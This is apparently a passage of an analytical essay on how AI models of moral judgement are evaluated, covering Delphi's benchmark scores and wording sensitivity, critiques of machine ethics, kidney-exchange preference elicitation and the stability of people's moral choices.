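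The article compares Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples. The GPT-3 figure averages automatic scores on the tests in the second and third rows. Delphi averages about 96% on those tests, so the comparison understates its lead. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 79.5% without examples. But Delphi had trained on the datasets that supplied the test questions and had learned their labelling conventions, so its lead doesn't show that it understood morality better.

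Many of the test items must also be easy, because a model trained on a thousandth of the data reached 86.9% accuracy. One source dataset excludes divisive topics such as capital punishment by design. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well a model handles questions on which people's values differ.

### Delphi's answers to reworded questions

A moral model should change its verdict when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording changes. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on the first ability, using 259 situations to which they had added context by hand. Delphi got 88.7% right, compared with 75.4% for the better of two GPT-3 set-ups.

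They illustrate failures of the second ability mainly with examples, so it is hard to say how common these failures are. Delphi labelled torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. It labelled practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It also labelled performing genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". The crowdworkers' values can't explain this last answer, since hardly anyone holds that view. Delphi had apparently learned to associate creating jobs with good acts.

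A larger test combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have" to "should have", it disagreed with only 0.2%. The first wording could be a claim about what the law allows, while the second is about what would be just, so the difference isn't clearly a framing effect.

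Delphi's developers also built a hybrid system to reduce its errors. The hybrid rewords a question, splits it into parts and asks Delphi about each. It adds rules such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, and selects the verdict that conflicts least with the others. Delphi gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", while the hybrid gave a negative one. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on a set of adversarial questions but 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. A developer who compared the two only on agreement with the Norm Bank's labels would therefore have kept the original Delphi.

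### Whether Delphi describes morality or prescribes it

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to training models to make moral judgements at all, and consider such models unsafe however accurate they are. They argue that Delphi can at best reproduce the judgements that the people who supplied its data held at the time, yet its verdict that an act is wrong is a prescription about what to do. They also argue that an average of existing opinions can't replace ethical debate, in which people challenge accepted views and sometimes change them, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts.

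Jiang and colleagues reply that one can describe moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, reports majority opinions without recommending them. The researchers say that going from "most people think this" to "this is right" would take further arguments, which they don't offer. They also say that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority.

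This is a good defence of collecting the data, but a weaker one of how Delphi presents its answers. Suppose 55% of people think a lie is okay and 45% think it is wrong. A survey would show both numbers. Delphi would output only "it's okay", and the user wouldn't learn that almost half of people disagree. Showing the percentages would reveal the disagreement, but it would not answer the point about debate, because a survey taken when most people accepted smoking in enclosed spaces would also have reported that view accurately.

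The two sides also disagree about contradictory judgements. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, Talat and colleagues wrote that we should expect conflicting judgements when describing ethics, but that they are "simply incommensurable" when prescribing it. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, as in reflective equilibrium. They are right that the starting judgements needn't agree, but they concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts as these methods require.

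They also suggest that averaging many judgements might approach objective moral truths, if there are any, just as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. This works only if the guesses don't all err in the same direction. Rawls accepted only the considered verdicts of competent judges, whereas the Norm Bank used crowdworkers' judgements as they were. Some are not moral judgements. Delphi calls drinking soy milk with a soy allergy bad, but Talat and colleagues point out that it is unhealthy rather than unethical.

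### From choices between patients to weights

Other researchers have modelled a single moral decision in more detail. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap with only one of the other two, so the third will not get a kidney from this exchange. Existing software may pick either of the two for the swap, for reasons that have nothing to do with the patients.

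In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) developed a way to break such ties using people's moral judgements. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should and shouldn't take into account. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which the researchers admit probably made people more likely to name it. The wording of a question can thus affect which facts a model includes, before anyone has compared two patients.

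A second group of 289 people chose between eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Half the participants saw each pair with the patients' positions swapped. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons. Being young didn't make up for both heavy drinking and cancer, since the 30-year-old with both won 43.5% of comparisons, while the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56.1%.

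A Bradley-Terry model turns people's choices between patients into weights. If people choose one patient over another 80% of the time, the first gets four times the weight of the second. The kidney exchange arranges as many transplants as possible and uses the weights only to choose between equally large sets of swaps. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little as long as the patients stayed in the same order. A framing effect that only widened or narrowed the gaps between patients' weights would therefore do little harm, but one that reversed the order of two patients could change who gets a kidney. The researchers offered the method as a demonstration and said that real use would need doctors, patients and policymakers to take part.

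A single set of weights can also hide disagreement. If half the participants think that heavy drinking matters a great deal and half think it is irrelevant, the model will give it a moderate weight that reflects neither view. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses this problem.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Freedman and colleagues asked about each pair only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's choices stayed the same over time. Sinnott-Armstrong, who argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, co-wrote both papers.

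Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients swapped between the left and right of the screen and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding anyone who had completed less than half the task.

In one difficult pair from the second study, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Participants chose A about 63% of the time.

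Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their own most common choice. Average stability was above 99% for pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the three controversial pairs in the second study. Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

These percentages overstate how consistent people were, because the measure can't fall below 50%. Somebody who tossed a coin on each of 20 occasions would score about 59% on average. Allowing for the reported variation between people, the equivalent test-retest consistency was roughly 80% to 83% for the controversial pairs, compared with 68% in the small study that repeated comparisons of chatbot answers. Some of the changes in people's answers may be order effects, since the layout varied between occasions.

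Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when a model of their priorities gave the two patients similar scores. The second result is partly circular, because the researchers fitted the model to all of a person's answers, and inconsistent answers to a pair make the two patients' scores more similar.

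Close decisions are especially useful to a modeller because they show how a person trades one consideration against another. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people also change their minds most on these decisions. Some people may have been indifferent between the options, though the choice would matter to the patients. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also considers indecision, alongside moral values, as part of human-AI alignment.

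*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences about kidney allocation repeatedly, so that a model learns their settled views rather than passing ones. This should reduce the influence of changes in mood, but not of framing that biases every sample in the same way.

### Whether simple models capture how people decide

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers were surprised that people didn't agree with themselves much more than with others.

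The comparison is uneven, however, because each single-session model learned from about 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions, at least 300 choices. Models that learn from more data make fewer random errors, so the comparison favors agreement between people over agreement between one person's sessions. The researchers also simulated people who always followed a fixed list of rules, and models of each simulated person's separate sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The small amount of data per session could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 79.6% and 100%.

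A model that predicts all of a person's choices might still misdescribe how the person made them. Suppose someone always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer and considers years of life gained only to break ties. A model that gives 100 points for each year of waiting and one point for each year of life gained would reproduce all of this person's choices in the study, where any difference in waiting time was at least two years. But if one patient had waited a month longer and the other would gain 25 more years of life, the person would choose the first and the model would choose the second, because the extra month is worth only about eight points and the extra years are worth 25.

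To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to include cases where the two methods disagree, and ask people for their reasons. A random sample of cases like the training data might contain no such cases.

### Three claims a high score might support

Readers might take a high score as evidence that a model predicts its raters' judgements, predicts what those raters would say after reflection, or gives correct verdicts. Each of these claims needs a different test.

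To show that a model predicts its raters, developers should test it on new cases, on another day and in more than one wording, then compare its accuracy with how consistently the raters answer the same questions. On the controversial kidney pairs, a model that always gave a person's usual answer would be right about 86% to 88% of the time. A model that has no information about what differs between occasions can't beat that, so a score of 85% on such pairs would be excellent. Delphi's graders didn't give their own verdicts on separate occasions, so its score has no such benchmark.

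To predict what raters would say on reflection, researchers need to ask them to reflect. They could give raters the relevant facts, arguments on both sides, both wordings of each case and any inconsistent answers the raters had given, then let them revise their verdicts. If raters change 15% of their yes-or-no verdicts, a model that perfectly predicts their first answers will still be 85% accurate on the final verdicts, but it will be wrong on every verdict that changed. Researchers should therefore report the model's accuracy on the changed verdicts.

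The researchers should also give different groups different wordings at the start. If the groups still disagree after reflecting, there is no single reflective verdict for the model to predict. This is a real possibility, since brief reflection didn't measurably reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

Showing that a model's verdicts are right takes a moral argument with at least one premise that doesn't come from the ratings, so collecting more ratings can't do it. In the human rights test, for example, Jiang and colleagues assumed that every group should have every right in the Universal Declaration. They counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error, and would have done so even if most crowdworkers had shared its opinion. Someone who rejected the Declaration would need reasons to accept it, which an accuracy score doesn't provide.

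### Preferences as the standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the view that an AI system should simply do what people prefer. People who hold that view would say that the last claim asks too much. One of the paper's objections is that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values. Two people might both give a kidney to the patient with children, one out of concern for the children and the other because they believe parents deserve more. A model would learn the same weight from both, although they would disagree about a parent whose children had grown up.

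They also argue that some values may be impossible to measure on one scale. Someone who can't choose between a patient with more years to gain and one who has waited longer may still be unable to choose if the first would gain an extra month. This person isn't indifferent, because the extra month would then settle the choice. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this, because it treats an even split between two options as equal value.

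Another objection is that the standard theory of rational choice requires only that preferences be coherent, and cruel or racist preferences can be coherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

The best defence of preferences starts from the problem that someone else would otherwise have to decide. Jiang and colleagues argue that people haven't agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who built their own principles into a system would be imposing their values on everyone else. People also usually know more about their own lives than a developer does. A defender could use what people would prefer after learning the facts and thinking them over as the standard, rather than their hasty answers.

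This defence is strong when a choice mainly affects the person making it, such as the tone of a letter they asked for. It is much weaker for allocating kidneys, because crowdworkers' preferences give them no authority over the patients. A defender could reply that everyone's informed preferences should count equally, including the patients'. That is attractive, but it is a moral principle about how to treat preferences, and it needs a defence whether or not most people prefer it.

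Negotiated standards are also subject to framing effects, because somebody has to word the proposals. People may accept a rule about "saving" patients that they would reject if it mentioned those left to die. But people negotiating a standard can object to the wording and suggest another, which a rater choosing between A and B cannot do.
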